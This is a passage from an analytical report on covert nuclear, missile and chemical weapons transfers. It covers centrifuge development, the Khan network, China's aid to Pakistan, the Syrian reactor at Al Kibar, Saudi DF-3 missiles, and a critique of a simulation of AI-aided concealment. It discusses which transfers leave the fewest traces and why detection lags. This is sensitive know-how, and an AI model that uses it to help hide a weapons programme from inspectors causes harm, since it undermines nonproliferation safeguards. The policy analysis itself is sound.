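The history of the gas centrifuge suggests that some states need no help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) reviewed centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could block. He says declassified American and British government studies support this. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

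Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. Kemp adds that such a secret plant is enormously difficult to detect.

If Kemp is right, export controls and monitoring of suppliers would miss the most capable cheats, because those states would have no supplier. But in MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the study, he said that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that their own institutions had held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

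Kemp disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it seems, because they studied different tasks. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about designing nuclear weapons, which few people have ever done. Kemp wrote about centrifuges, which depend on ordinary engineering and manufacturing skills that have spread widely since the 1960s. A state could therefore manage to build centrifuges but still struggle to design a weapon.

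Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, reviewed the technical progress of Iran, Libya and North Korea, all customers of the Khan network, and found that none had significantly cut its development time. Montgomery later described some of the reasons in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Khan had stolen plans for a centrifuge that its European developer had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Khan's customers also received some used and broken parts. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how.

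Montgomery also cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge from the stolen plans, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average. This comparison is the best quantitative evidence in the debate, but it may overstate how much outside help slows a program, because Pakistan was copying a more complicated machine and had a weaker industrial base than independent developers such as Italy and Sweden.

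North Korea did better than Khan's other customers. It picked the better of his centrifuge designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. The centrifuges didn't speed up its first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium, but they have no doubt enlarged its stockpile since.

Albright and Hinderstein, two analysts of nuclear smuggling, think that without Khan's network Iran would probably never have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Montgomery's finding that Iran was slow doesn't refute this, because a bad design can delay a programme for years even if the programme wouldn't exist without it. Settling the question would require knowing what Iran would have done without Khan. Kemp's history suggests that Iran could have developed a simpler centrifuge, but not that its leaders would have had the patience or confidence to try.

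### What each kind of transfer leaves behind

The table sorts transfers roughly from the largest footprint to the smallest. It also lists what the recipient still has to do, because that work can expose the programme even if the transfer goes unnoticed.

| What moves | Traces of the transfer | Work left for the recipient | Traces of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plants | Many shipments, large payments, foreign construction crews | Running and repairing the plant, supplying raw material | Buildings, power use, heat, orders for spare parts |
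| Components | Repeated orders for unusual parts, brokers, freight records | Assembly, testing, making whatever is missing | More orders, workshops, the finished plant |
| Resident experts | Travel, housing, salaries, absence from their usual jobs | Obtaining equipment and materials, building the plant | Purchases and construction |
| Finished weapons or nuclear material | One or a few guarded shipments, gaps in the supplier's stocks | For weapons, storage and upkeep; for material, making the weapon | Guarded sites, small workshops |
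| Drawings and files | A meeting or a message | Nearly everything | All the purchases, buildings and tests of a full programme |

In most rows, a smaller transfer leaves more work for the recipient. The Arms Control Association notes that a buyer of a whole plant gets it quickly, avoids the cost of research and takes less risk than it would by copying imported parts. Libya apparently wanted these advantages when it began its most serious attempt to get nuclear weapons in 1997. A buyer of drawings saves only the design work and may still face dozens of steps, each of which could be discovered.

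Finished material is an exception to the pattern. Enriched uranium for a bomb can travel in one shipment, and it spares the recipient the production stage, which is the easiest for outsiders to see. Only the small-scale work of making the weapon remains. A gift of material is therefore the most worrying transfer for anyone who relies on detection. A supplier also has the most reason to refuse it, since it gives up its own stock and lets another government build a bomb fairly soon.

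Components expose both the supplier and the recipient. Khan's customers all used the same centrifuge parts, so intelligence services learned which orders to look for, and the discovery of the network revealed work in Pakistan as well as in the receiving countries. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes with dimensions that pointed to centrifuges, and samples that it later gave to the United States carried traces of highly enriched uranium. But orders can also mislead, as when Iraq ordered aluminium tubes that turned out to be for rockets.

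Experts leave fewer shipping records but are hard to replace. In the 1930s, the Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, but according to Dennis, other laboratories often failed to build one without somebody who had trained at Berkeley. If weapons work is similar, a government may learn more by watching where a few dozen specialists travel than by trying to track every document.

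The traces in the last column of the table are left in the recipient's country, which limits how much they deter the supplier. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant have caught the state that built it, but they may never learn who sent the drawings, especially if that state's engineers have since changed the design. A supplier of information can therefore expect to escape punishment even if the programme it helped is discovered.

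### A simulated race between hiding and finding

New technology could also shrink the recipient's share of the footprint. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, worry about three developments. 3D printing might let a state make controlled parts domestically. Cheap commercial components might replace specialised ones that attract attention. AI models might replace some of the experienced people a programme would otherwise have to recruit. Satellites and software for analysing trade data are also improving, but Allison and Herzog expect governments to adopt them in jumps, usually after a crisis.

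They built a simulation of the next ten years to explore which side gains. It has a score for the ability to hide a weapons programme, which starts at 20, and a score for the ability to detect one, which starts at 50. After t years the hiding score is

120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

an S-shaped curve that rises quickly at first and levels off near 120. The growth rate g takes three values. In "Limited AI" the hiding score initially doubles about every three years, in line with the spread of 3D printing. In "Disruptive AI" it doubles in about two years, roughly the interval between two well-known OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. In "Transformative AI" it doubles every seven months, the pace of some AI capabilities in 2025. The detection score rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In an alternative that they call a "moonshot", governments invest early and gain 12, 10 and 10 points in years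 1, 3 and 6.

The chance of detecting a hidden programme depends on the gap d, the hiding score minus the detection score:

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4d)).

It therefore never falls below 10%. With the moonshot, 0.6 replaces 0.4. States start hidden programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years. In some runs, Allison and Herzog add "opportunism", which raises this rate up to fourfold as the hiding score's lead grows large. The table gives their results for the chance that at least one programme escapes detection within ten years.

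| Growth of hiding ability | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if technology improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they favour controlling the technology itself and trying to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons. They describe the model as a way to structure thinking rather than a forecast, which is fair because its assumptions determine most of the result.

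The detection formula works almost like a switch. Observers have a 98% chance of finding a programme when detection leads by 10 points, and a 12% chance when hiding leads by 10. The simulation's result therefore depends almost entirely on when one of these two invented scores overtakes the other. Without opportunism, the expected number of undetected programmes is close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years in which hiding is ahead. In the Limited AI case, hiding takes the lead after 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years and gives 0.17 programmes. Even if hiding led from the first day, the figure would reach only 0.45.

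That date also explains the moonshot's near-perfect result in the Limited AI case. The improved detection score reaches 82 and stays there, while the hiding score keeps climbing towards 120. By the model's formula, the hiding score passes 82 after about 10.3 years, four months after the simulation ends. Over 15 years, the moonshot would look much less effective. Allison and Herzog tested other ceilings for the hiding score, but only between 100 and 140. With a ceiling below 82, the improved detectors would stay ahead permanently.

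Allison and Herzog's starting assumptions favour the detectors. They chose the slope of their formula to reflect the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions, but with a 30-point lead the formula gives today's observers a better than 99.99% chance of detection. That is hard to reconcile with Iraq, whose large secret programme inspectors mostly missed before 1991. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

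The largest numbers in the table come from opportunism. Allison and Herzog say its settings rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They have more support for the basic rate of one programme every 20 years. One of their arguments is that the world discovered two new secret programmes between 1991 and 2024, in Iran and Syria, or about 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out any programmes that stayed hidden, which are the ones the model is meant to estimate.

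The most important assumption is that hiding a nuclear programme gets easier as fast as AI or 3D printing improves. Montgomery doubts this because a state needs considerable skill and machinery to print good parts, and its orders for special metal powders could reveal the programme, just as orders for aluminium tubes did. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI differs from earlier technologies because commercial use means most states will already have people who know how to use it. That may help a state with design and planning, but it does less to hide the plant. Montgomery points out that a hall of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as a hall of ordinary ones.

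## Case histories of secret nuclear assistance

Allison and Herzog had to invent their detection scores, but some real dates are available for comparison. Officials and historians have reconstructed four cases of secret nuclear assistance in enough detail to show when the help began, when outsiders first suspected it and when they first had firm knowledge of it. Firm knowledge means that at least one foreign government held evidence it considered conclusive, even if it told nobody.

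### China's help to Pakistan

China and Pakistan grew close in the 1960s because both had hostile relations with India. When the United States stopped selling arms to India and Pakistan in 1965, China became Pakistan's main supplier, according to the National Security Archive (2004). Soldiers, engineers and cargo could therefore travel between the two countries for lawful reasons long before any nuclear deal. China's early nuclear help contradicted its stated policy but broke no treaty, because China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and Pakistan has never joined.

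Two separate accounts date the start of China's nuclear assistance to Pakistan to the mid-1970s. According to a US intelligence estimate of January 1983, released in censored form by Burr (2013) in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, China agreed verbally in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability and made a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. A. Q. Khan wrote that Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, settled the terms in mid-1976.

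American officials took years to conclude that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. In September 1979, a senior arms control official told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was helping. Less than three months later, the CIA compiled a top-secret review of evidence that China might be helping, but could not say what the cooperation consisted of. When American diplomats asked China directly in 1982, they could not get an "unequivocal answer". By June 1983, State Department analysts were confident that China had helped Pakistan produce fissile material, and thought it had possibly helped design a bomb. They still did not know the current status of the cooperation, as the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) recounts.

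Khan claimed that a Pakistani military transport plane left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. Smith and Warrick report this in *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*, a Washington Post article based on his private writings. Khan put the amount of uranium at 50 kg, which would fill less than three litres. One air force flight with so small a load leaves about as little to detect as a physical transfer can.

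Khan described much heavier traffic from Pakistan to China, which wanted his stolen centrifuge designs for its own lagging enrichment programme. He wrote that Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of machines and instruments for a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong, and that teams from each country spent weeks at a time in the other. In return, China supplied 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The only hint of this exchange in the uncensored parts of the American documents is the 1983 estimate's mention of Chinese "involvement" in Pakistan's enrichment programme. Burr takes this to mean that Pakistan was sharing centrifuge technology with China.

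Khan had a motive to implicate others, because he wrote these accounts around the time Pakistan detained him for selling nuclear technology and he wanted to show that generals and politicians had approved his dealings. Pakistan called the newspaper's report baseless, and China declined to discuss his specific claims. Still, US officials told Smith and Warrick that they had known about the uranium for decades and had once confronted China privately.

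Khan is the only source for the details of the flight and for what happened next. He wrote that Pakistan kept the Chinese uranium in storage until 1985, by which time it had made a few bombs from its own uranium, and that China then let it keep the loan as a gift. Burr writes that Pakistan would barely have one weapon in 1987. The later date seems safer, because Khan liked to boast about how fast his laboratory worked.

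Physical evidence of the design transfer turned up in Libya. When the country gave up its weapons programme, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the bomb-design papers that Pakistani suppliers had sold it. The National Security Archive noted in 2004 that no earlier public evidence had conclusively tied China to Pakistan's weapons programme. By Khan's account, China had handed over the blueprint more than 20 years before. A supplier of drawings can usually expect to stay hidden, but China could not control what Khan did with its papers, and the Chinese text was left untranslated.

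It isn't clear how much Pakistan gained. Smith and Warrick write that the uranium and blueprint significantly sped up its work, while Dennis sees little effect. If the uranium stayed in storage for three years, its main value was as insurance in case Israel or India bombed Pakistan's plants, which is the reason Khan gives for the military ruler's request. At different times, American analysts underestimated the help and overestimated what Pakistan could do with it. They misjudged the programme's pace in 1982, when they estimated that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986.

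### The ring magnets

The next Chinese transfer to become public involved ring magnets, much smaller objects that help hold the top of a centrifuge's spinning cylinder in place without touching it. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold 5,000 of them to Khan's laboratory. Eurasia Review's *China’s Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* names the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state's main nuclear company, and gives the price as $70,000, a payment too small to attract much attention from a bank.

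According to an account by the reporter who broke the story, published by the Hoover Institution, the U.S. National Security Agency intercepted a message revealing the sale about a year after China completed it in December 1994. The public learned of it in February 1996 from his article in the Washington Times. Sources disagree about the date of the sale. The New York Times placed the shipment after June 1994, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* dates the reported sale to 1995.

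In *Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Third Countries* (Congressional Record, 1996), a senator cites unnamed experts who thought that magnets allegedly bought from China would let Pakistan upgrade 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges a year. That would be a large return on a $70,000 purchase, but no measurement supports the estimate, and the senator was arguing for a firm response. He also noted that Pakistan had denied the sale but China had not.

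By then China was bound by the treaty, and the dispute shifted from what had happened to whether it was forbidden. The United States accepted that the magnets were not on the list of controlled equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, but argued that the sale violated the spirit of the treaty. In May 1996 China promised not to sell ring magnets to non-nuclear states or assist nuclear plants outside safeguards.

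The seller belonged to the Chinese state, but that did not show whether the leadership had approved the sale. The National Security Archive suggests that central authorities may have been losing control of a more complex economy. It also describes intercepts indicating that the same company was still making deals with Pakistan months after the May pledge, though outsiders don't know whether it completed them. In 1997 the Clinton administration told Congress that it had no direct evidence of transfers to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme since the pledge.

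### Khan's sales to Iran and Libya

Khan's laboratory had learned to buy centrifuge parts from European firms despite export controls. From 1987 he and his partners used some of the same contacts, together with surplus Pakistani equipment, to sell centrifuge technology to other countries. Trading companies in Dubai handled many of the orders, and in the early 2000s a factory in Malaysia made parts for the network.

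Iran was Khan's first customer. It later told the IAEA that it had obtained centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987, followed by parts for about 500 machines in the mid-1990s. Western governments suspected during the 1990s that Iran was seeking equipment for a centrifuge programme, but they could not tell from this what Khan had supplied. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found more than 100 centrifuges installed in a pilot plant, next to underground halls meant for about 50,000.

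Uranium particles on Iran's enrichment equipment helped to reveal its foreign supplier. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths, and laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never made. Iran said the particles must have arrived on imported parts, which meant admitting that it had foreign suppliers. The IAEA later found that most of the particles matched samples from Pakistani equipment. By then Iran could make many of the parts itself, so closing down the supply network could not remove the knowledge it had already gained.

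Libya began buying from A. Q. Khan's network in 1997. It received 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, then ordered 10,000 of a better model. In late 2001 or early 2002 it also received bomb-design papers. An official inquiry under Lord Butler disclosed in 2004 that by April 2000 British intelligence analysts believed the network was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya.

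The CIA had recruited sources inside the network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supervised production at the Malaysian factory, later said publicly that he was one of them and had told the agency about a shipment to Libya. In October 2003 the German freighter BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya when its owner, at the German government's request, diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors there found thousands of parts in its containers. They were acting on a tip about the ship, without which the containers would have looked like ordinary industrial freight.

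Libya had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States, and it renounced its weapons programmes that December. It had assembled a few small test groups of centrifuges but had no working enrichment plant. The seizure denied Libya equipment it could not easily have made, so this is the clearest example of timely detection among the four cases.

British and American intelligence had watched Khan's network for about three years before the seizure. Waiting helped them map its suppliers and workshops, but Libya received the bomb design while they waited. An earlier seizure might have kept the design from Libya, or it might only have led Khan to change his routes.

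Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's authority, but in private he wrote that he had acted with it. Pakistan pardoned him and never let foreign investigators question him directly, so the contradiction remains unresolved. According to the National Security Archive, the discovery that his network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea came between 2002 and 2004. The public found out around then, but intelligence services knew about the Libyan sales earlier.

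### North Korea's exchanges with Pakistan

Pakistan wanted a missile that could reach Indian cities, and North Korea sold it one in the 1990s. Khan's laboratory ran both the missile project and the centrifuge program. The missile deal was therefore a good reason for North Korean engineers to visit the place where Pakistan kept its enrichment technology, and for cargo planes to fly between the two countries.

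Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan from 1999 to 2008, wrote in his memoir that he received a report in 1999 that North Korean nuclear experts, posing as missile engineers, were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at A. Q. Khan's laboratory. He also wrote that Khan sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, a flow meter and special oils. These details apparently come from Pakistan's questioning of Khan, so he is the main source in this case too.

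Press reports in late 2002 said that American intelligence had watched a Pakistani transport plane pick up missile parts at a North Korean airfield that July. This fit a missile trade that was already well known. It was much harder to establish what the plane had carried to North Korea, and President Musharraf maintained that Pakistan had paid for the missiles in cash, not nuclear technology.

It is also hard to say when the United States went from suspecting that North Korea was enriching uranium to knowing it. In 2002 the CIA concluded that North Korea was building an enrichment plant, and in October American diplomats confronted officials in Pyongyang. The diplomats thought they had heard an admission, but North Korea then denied making one. In 2007 American intelligence officials said they were only moderately confident that the programme had reached production scale. The doubts ended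 in November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges.

This case has the least documentary evidence of the four. The aluminium tubes and uranium traces described earlier support the conclusion that North Korea was enriching uranium, and its centrifuges resembled Khan's. But the evidence doesn't show whether Pakistan's army approved an exchange or whether Khan used an official missile deal as cover for his own business.

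### The reactor at Al Kibar

North Korea was a supplier in the fourth case. The main account is the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which unnamed officials told reporters what they had known and when. It is unusually detailed, but it gives only one government's version, and the officials refused to discuss their sources.

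According to the officials, nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria probably began as early as 1997. They worked out that date later, after information acquired in 2001 allowed analysts to make sense of older reports and recognise some of the North Koreans in them as nuclear specialists. Senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor.

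By 2003, US intelligence analysts judged from who was meeting whom that the contacts between North Korea and Syria were probably nuclear-related. They did not know what the two countries were building, or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building in a canyon near the Euphrates, at a site they called Al Kibar.

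The building looked finished but had no obvious cooling system, heavy ventilation or large electricity supply, any of which might have suggested a reactor. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof, which hid an outline similar to that of the reactor at Yongbyon. A separate source reported that a North Korean nuclear organisation was involved in moving cargo to Syria in 2006, probably to this site.

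In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained several dozen handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. They showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods. Analysts matched windows, doors and holes in the walls with satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. U.S. officials would not say who took the photographs or how the United States got them. Later press accounts say that Israeli agents copied them from a Syrian official's computer.

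By early August 2007 Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house for cooling water, and the Americans could see no outside work left to do on the reactor. They thought it could start at any time, though it would more likely need weeks or months of testing first. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria then demolished the remains, often at night or under tarpaulins, and buried the site. The demolition exposed thick concrete structures that matched the photographs.

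The officials gave a separate level of confidence for each conclusion, which shows how unevenly the evidence supported them.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher after the strike |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low |

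The last rating surprised the reporters. The officials explained that they believed the reactor was for weapons because it was badly suited to generating electricity or to research, but they had not found the rest of a weapons programme. They knew of no plant near the site for separating plutonium from used fuel, and could not say where Syria would get its uranium. A reporter pointed out that the reactor's basic design was British and had been public for decades, so Syria could have copied it without North Korean help. The officials replied that they had ten years of evidence of contacts between the two countries, and that a senior North Korean delegation had visited Syria shortly after the attack and met people from the secret programme.

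The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) was less cautious and said that the administration was "convinced" of North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor. The IAEA had not known about it, although Syria had been a party to the treaty since 1969. VOA quotes the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, as saying that Syria was obliged to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. This conclusion supports the American account of the building, but is weaker evidence of who helped to build it.

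North Korea's motive was apparently money. When a reporter asked about it, two intelligence officials answered "cash". They had considered and rejected the idea that the reactor was meant to make plutonium for North Korea itself.

Some experts saw the decision to publish the evidence as a warning to other governments. The Christian Science Monitor's *With Syria 'reactor' video, U.S. sends a warning* sums up the message as "we see more than you think". But the late discovery could make that warning less discouraging to a government considering a similar deal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* says the United States identified the reactor only in the spring of 2007. That was six years after construction began and possibly months before the reactor could have started running.

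### From start to firm knowledge

The table brings the dates together. Some are approximate, because the participants disagree or because analysts reconstructed them later.

| Transfer | Start | First suspicion | Firm knowledge | Years from start | What the recipient had by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to Pakistan: help with weapons | 1976 | 1979 | 1983 | 7 | Help with enrichment, probably a bomb design |
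| China to Pakistan: ring magnets | 1994 | No earlier sign known | 1995 | 1 | The magnets |
| Khan network to Iran | 1987 | 1990s | 2003 | 16 | A pilot plant and the means to expand it |
| Khan network to Libya | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 at the latest | Up to 6 | Test centrifuges, a bomb design |
| Pakistan or Khan to North Korea | About 1997 | 1999 | 2002, disputed until 2010 | 5 to 13 | Sample centrifuges and training, later a plant |
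| North Korea to Syria | 1997 (contacts), 2001 (construction) | 2001 | 2007 | 10 or 6 | A nearly finished reactor without fuel |

Except for the magnets, the transfers went on for about five years or more before outsiders had firm knowledge of them. The length of the delay matters less than what the recipient could still lose when the transfer was discovered. Libya and Syria lost large items that they had bought and could not replace. Iran and North Korea had learned to make their own centrifuges, and Pakistan already had China's help. In the earlier model, those three recipients kept the gain, so only a separate penalty could have made them regret the deal.

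In all these cases except the magnets, outsiders saw some of the movement before they understood it. American analysts had reports of North Korean visitors to Syria and satellite images of the building. Pakistani planes flew to North Korea in plain view. A known missile trade could explain the planes, and the building could have had almost any purpose. Outsiders usually learned what they had seen from a person or a document: the photographs from inside the Syrian reactor, Khan's associates, the Iranian exiles, and the Chinese papers in Libya.

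The magnets and the uranium particles are exceptions. An intercepted message was enough to expose the magnet sale because it linked a custom-made centrifuge part to a laboratory known for enriching uranium. In Iran, laboratory analysis of the particles gave inspectors evidence of foreign parts without an informant's help. But the inspectors could take samples at Natanz only because someone had already revealed the site publicly.

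These histories suggest that an extra step in a secret transfer doesn't necessarily make detection more likely. Observers could often notice a step, but this did little good if the step had an innocent explanation. More satellite images of the Syrian building would mostly have shown the same blank walls. But a single insider could explain dozens of steps at once, as Tinner apparently did for the Libyan orders. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on whether someone with access talks or loses control of a computer, and a supplier can't easily estimate that chance in advance.

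Large procurement networks may be easier to recognise. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, recommend government watch lists of key goods, because an unusual combination of orders can reveal a programme even when each order looks harmless. They report that centrifuge purchases dominate the known cases of illicit nuclear trade. This may be because centrifuge programmes need many imports, or because investigators know what centrifuge orders look like.

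All four case histories involve transfers that were eventually discovered. The table therefore omits transfers that were never found, which are complete failures of detection, and transfers that governments considered but abandoned for fear of discovery, which are complete successes of deterrence. It can show how long discovery took in these cases, but not what share of all secret transfers are discovered.

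Researchers disagree about whether countries need foreign help to develop nuclear weapons. Albright and colleagues write that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued nuclear weapons in the previous 50 years depended on foreign supplies in important ways. Kemp thinks most states could build a simple centrifuge alone. Both may be right, since a programme with no foreign suppliers would be harder to find and less likely to appear in counts of known programmes.

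### Claims about Russia, China, North Korea and Iran

Russia has grown closer to North Korea and Iran since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and both have supplied it with weapons. Many analysts worry that Russia will give them nuclear technology in return. *Nuclear Cooperation Among the 'Axis of Aggressors'* (2025) collects the claims. It is a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strong pressure on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The memo acknowledges that little information about the four countries' nuclear cooperation is public.

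Its chart records nuclear cooperation between five of the six possible pairs of countries and lists only the pairing of Iran and North Korea as unknown. It does not separate lawful projects, private smuggling and secret state assistance, although the evidence for the three is very different.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Russia supplied fuel for a Chinese fast reactor in 2022 | Shipment by Russia's state nuclear company | Known trade; use for weapons is an inference |
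| Russia built the Bushehr power plant in Iran and agreed in April 2025 to build another | Known contracts | Civil cooperation |
| Firms in China export nuclear- and missile-related goods to Iran and North Korea | US officials, prosecutions and sanctions | Official finding about firms |
| Russia is helping North Korea to improve its nuclear missiles | Reports | Not established in public |
| Russia may help Iran to build a weapon | Concern among US and NATO officials | A warning about the future |
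| North Korea is helping Iran's nuclear programme | Unconfirmed reports | Unknown |

FDD calls the fuel shipment direct help for China's nuclear weapons expansion, because the reactor could produce plutonium. The shipment may have that effect, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping non-nuclear states build weapons would not cover it, because China is one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. Similar help to Iran would break the treaty. The treaty also does not recognise North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state, although the country announced its withdrawal in 2003.

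According to US officials cited in a 2024 Congressional Research Service report, which the memo quotes, the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers since the 1990s, but companies and individuals in China continue to export relevant goods. FDD argues that the many prosecutions show that Beijing ignores or enables this trade. The prosecutions do show that the trade continues, but, like other smuggling cases, they are weak evidence of a decision by the state.

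The longest-running claim is that Iran and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear technology. They have cooperated extensively on missiles. Both also bought centrifuge technology from Khan, so similarities between their centrifuges are weak evidence of contact between them. At the 2008 briefing on Al Kibar, U.S. officials said they knew of no nuclear connection between the two countries but were worried about one. In 2025, FDD's memo still listed the question as open.

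In 2025, newspapers described a 2024 visit by Iranian nuclear scientists to Russian research institutes, and South Korean media reported that Russia had given North Korea reactor modules for a submarine. Neither report established that Russia had transferred nuclear weapons technology. American analysts saw similar visits by scientists in Syria for years before they knew what the visits meant.

FDD suggests watching for signs such as intercepted shipments, university exchanges, and technical advances that only outside know-how could explain. Intercepted shipments would be fairly strong evidence. Sudden technical progress would be weaker evidence, because outsiders have often misjudged what a programme could do by itself, as the Americans did with Pakistan in 1982. University exchanges are so common that they would produce many false alarms.

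The lack of public proof is only modestly reassuring. Most of the transfers in the table took between five and 16 years to confirm. At that pace, a secret nuclear transfer that began in 2023 would be confirmed between 2028 and 2039.

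## Case histories of missile, chemical and biological transfers

A long-range missile is far larger than a centrifuge, while a bacterial culture fits in a shirt pocket. A poison gas plant needs much the same pipes and valves as a pesticide factory. If outsiders notice a transfer sooner when the items are large and easy to tell apart from civilian goods, missile transfers should be the easiest to detect and transfers of bacterial cultures the hardest.

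### China's missiles for Saudi Arabia

In March 1988 American officials found that Saudi Arabia was installing Chinese DF-3 missiles (which the officials called CSS-2s). The DF-3 is about 24 metres long and has a range of nearly 2,000 miles. China designed it to carry nuclear warheads and had never before sold a missile of that range abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *Threat to Mideast Military Balance* reconstructed the discovery from interviews with US officials, who admitted missing early clues.

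In July 1985 Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador to the United States, made a surprise visit to Beijing. The US Congress had just refused to sell his country fighter aircraft and short-range missiles. Saudi Arabia still recognised Taiwan's government, so people in Beijing who noticed the trip guessed that he had come to discuss diplomatic relations. American analysts later concluded that he had come to buy missiles, that the two sides reached a final deal in 1986, and that Saudi personnel began training in China soon afterwards. One US expert thought perhaps no more than eight or ten people in China knew of the talks.

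China delivered the first missiles in 1987, hidden in a shipment of weapons that Saudi Arabia had bought on Iraq's behalf, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Saudi Rattles Its Saber*. American analysts saw signs of Chinese arms arriving but assumed that Saudi Arabia was only passing them on to other countries in the region, which was apparently true of most of the cargo.

A reconnaissance photograph revealed China's missile sale to Saudi Arabia. An official whose office tracked airstrip construction around the world thought the new Saudi airfield in the photograph resembled a Chinese missile site. Experts on China's military agreed, and Middle East specialists confirmed it within 48 hours. A source in Congress suspected that an informant had told the Americans where to look. NTI dates the discovery slightly earlier, to January 1988, when Chinese organisations began helping to build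 the bases.

Outsiders therefore learned of the missiles within about two years of the deal, sooner than in most of the nuclear cases. They could have learned even earlier, since the base had been under construction since 1987, but Saudi Arabia was friendly and analysts were focused on Iran and the Persian Gulf. They also couldn't tell from finding the base how many missiles there were. US officials first estimated 20 to 24, and *Saudi Arabia*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a later figure of 50.

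The United States confronted the Saudis on 6 March 1988 and obtained an assurance that the missiles had no nuclear warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Saudi Arabia also announced that it would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it kept the missiles and refused to let Americans see them. China's foreign minister confirmed the sale in April and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Defends Its Sale of Mid-Range Missiles to Saudis*, argued that it would help to stabilise the Middle East. The case is good evidence about hiding large objects, but it doesn't show how governments respond to a proven violation, because no treaty banned such sales and China did not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime.

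### West German firms and the Rabta plant

In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, about 60 miles outside Tripoli. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* cites reports that private companies from a dozen countries helped and that the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie played a central role. The West German government received warnings for years before it acted.

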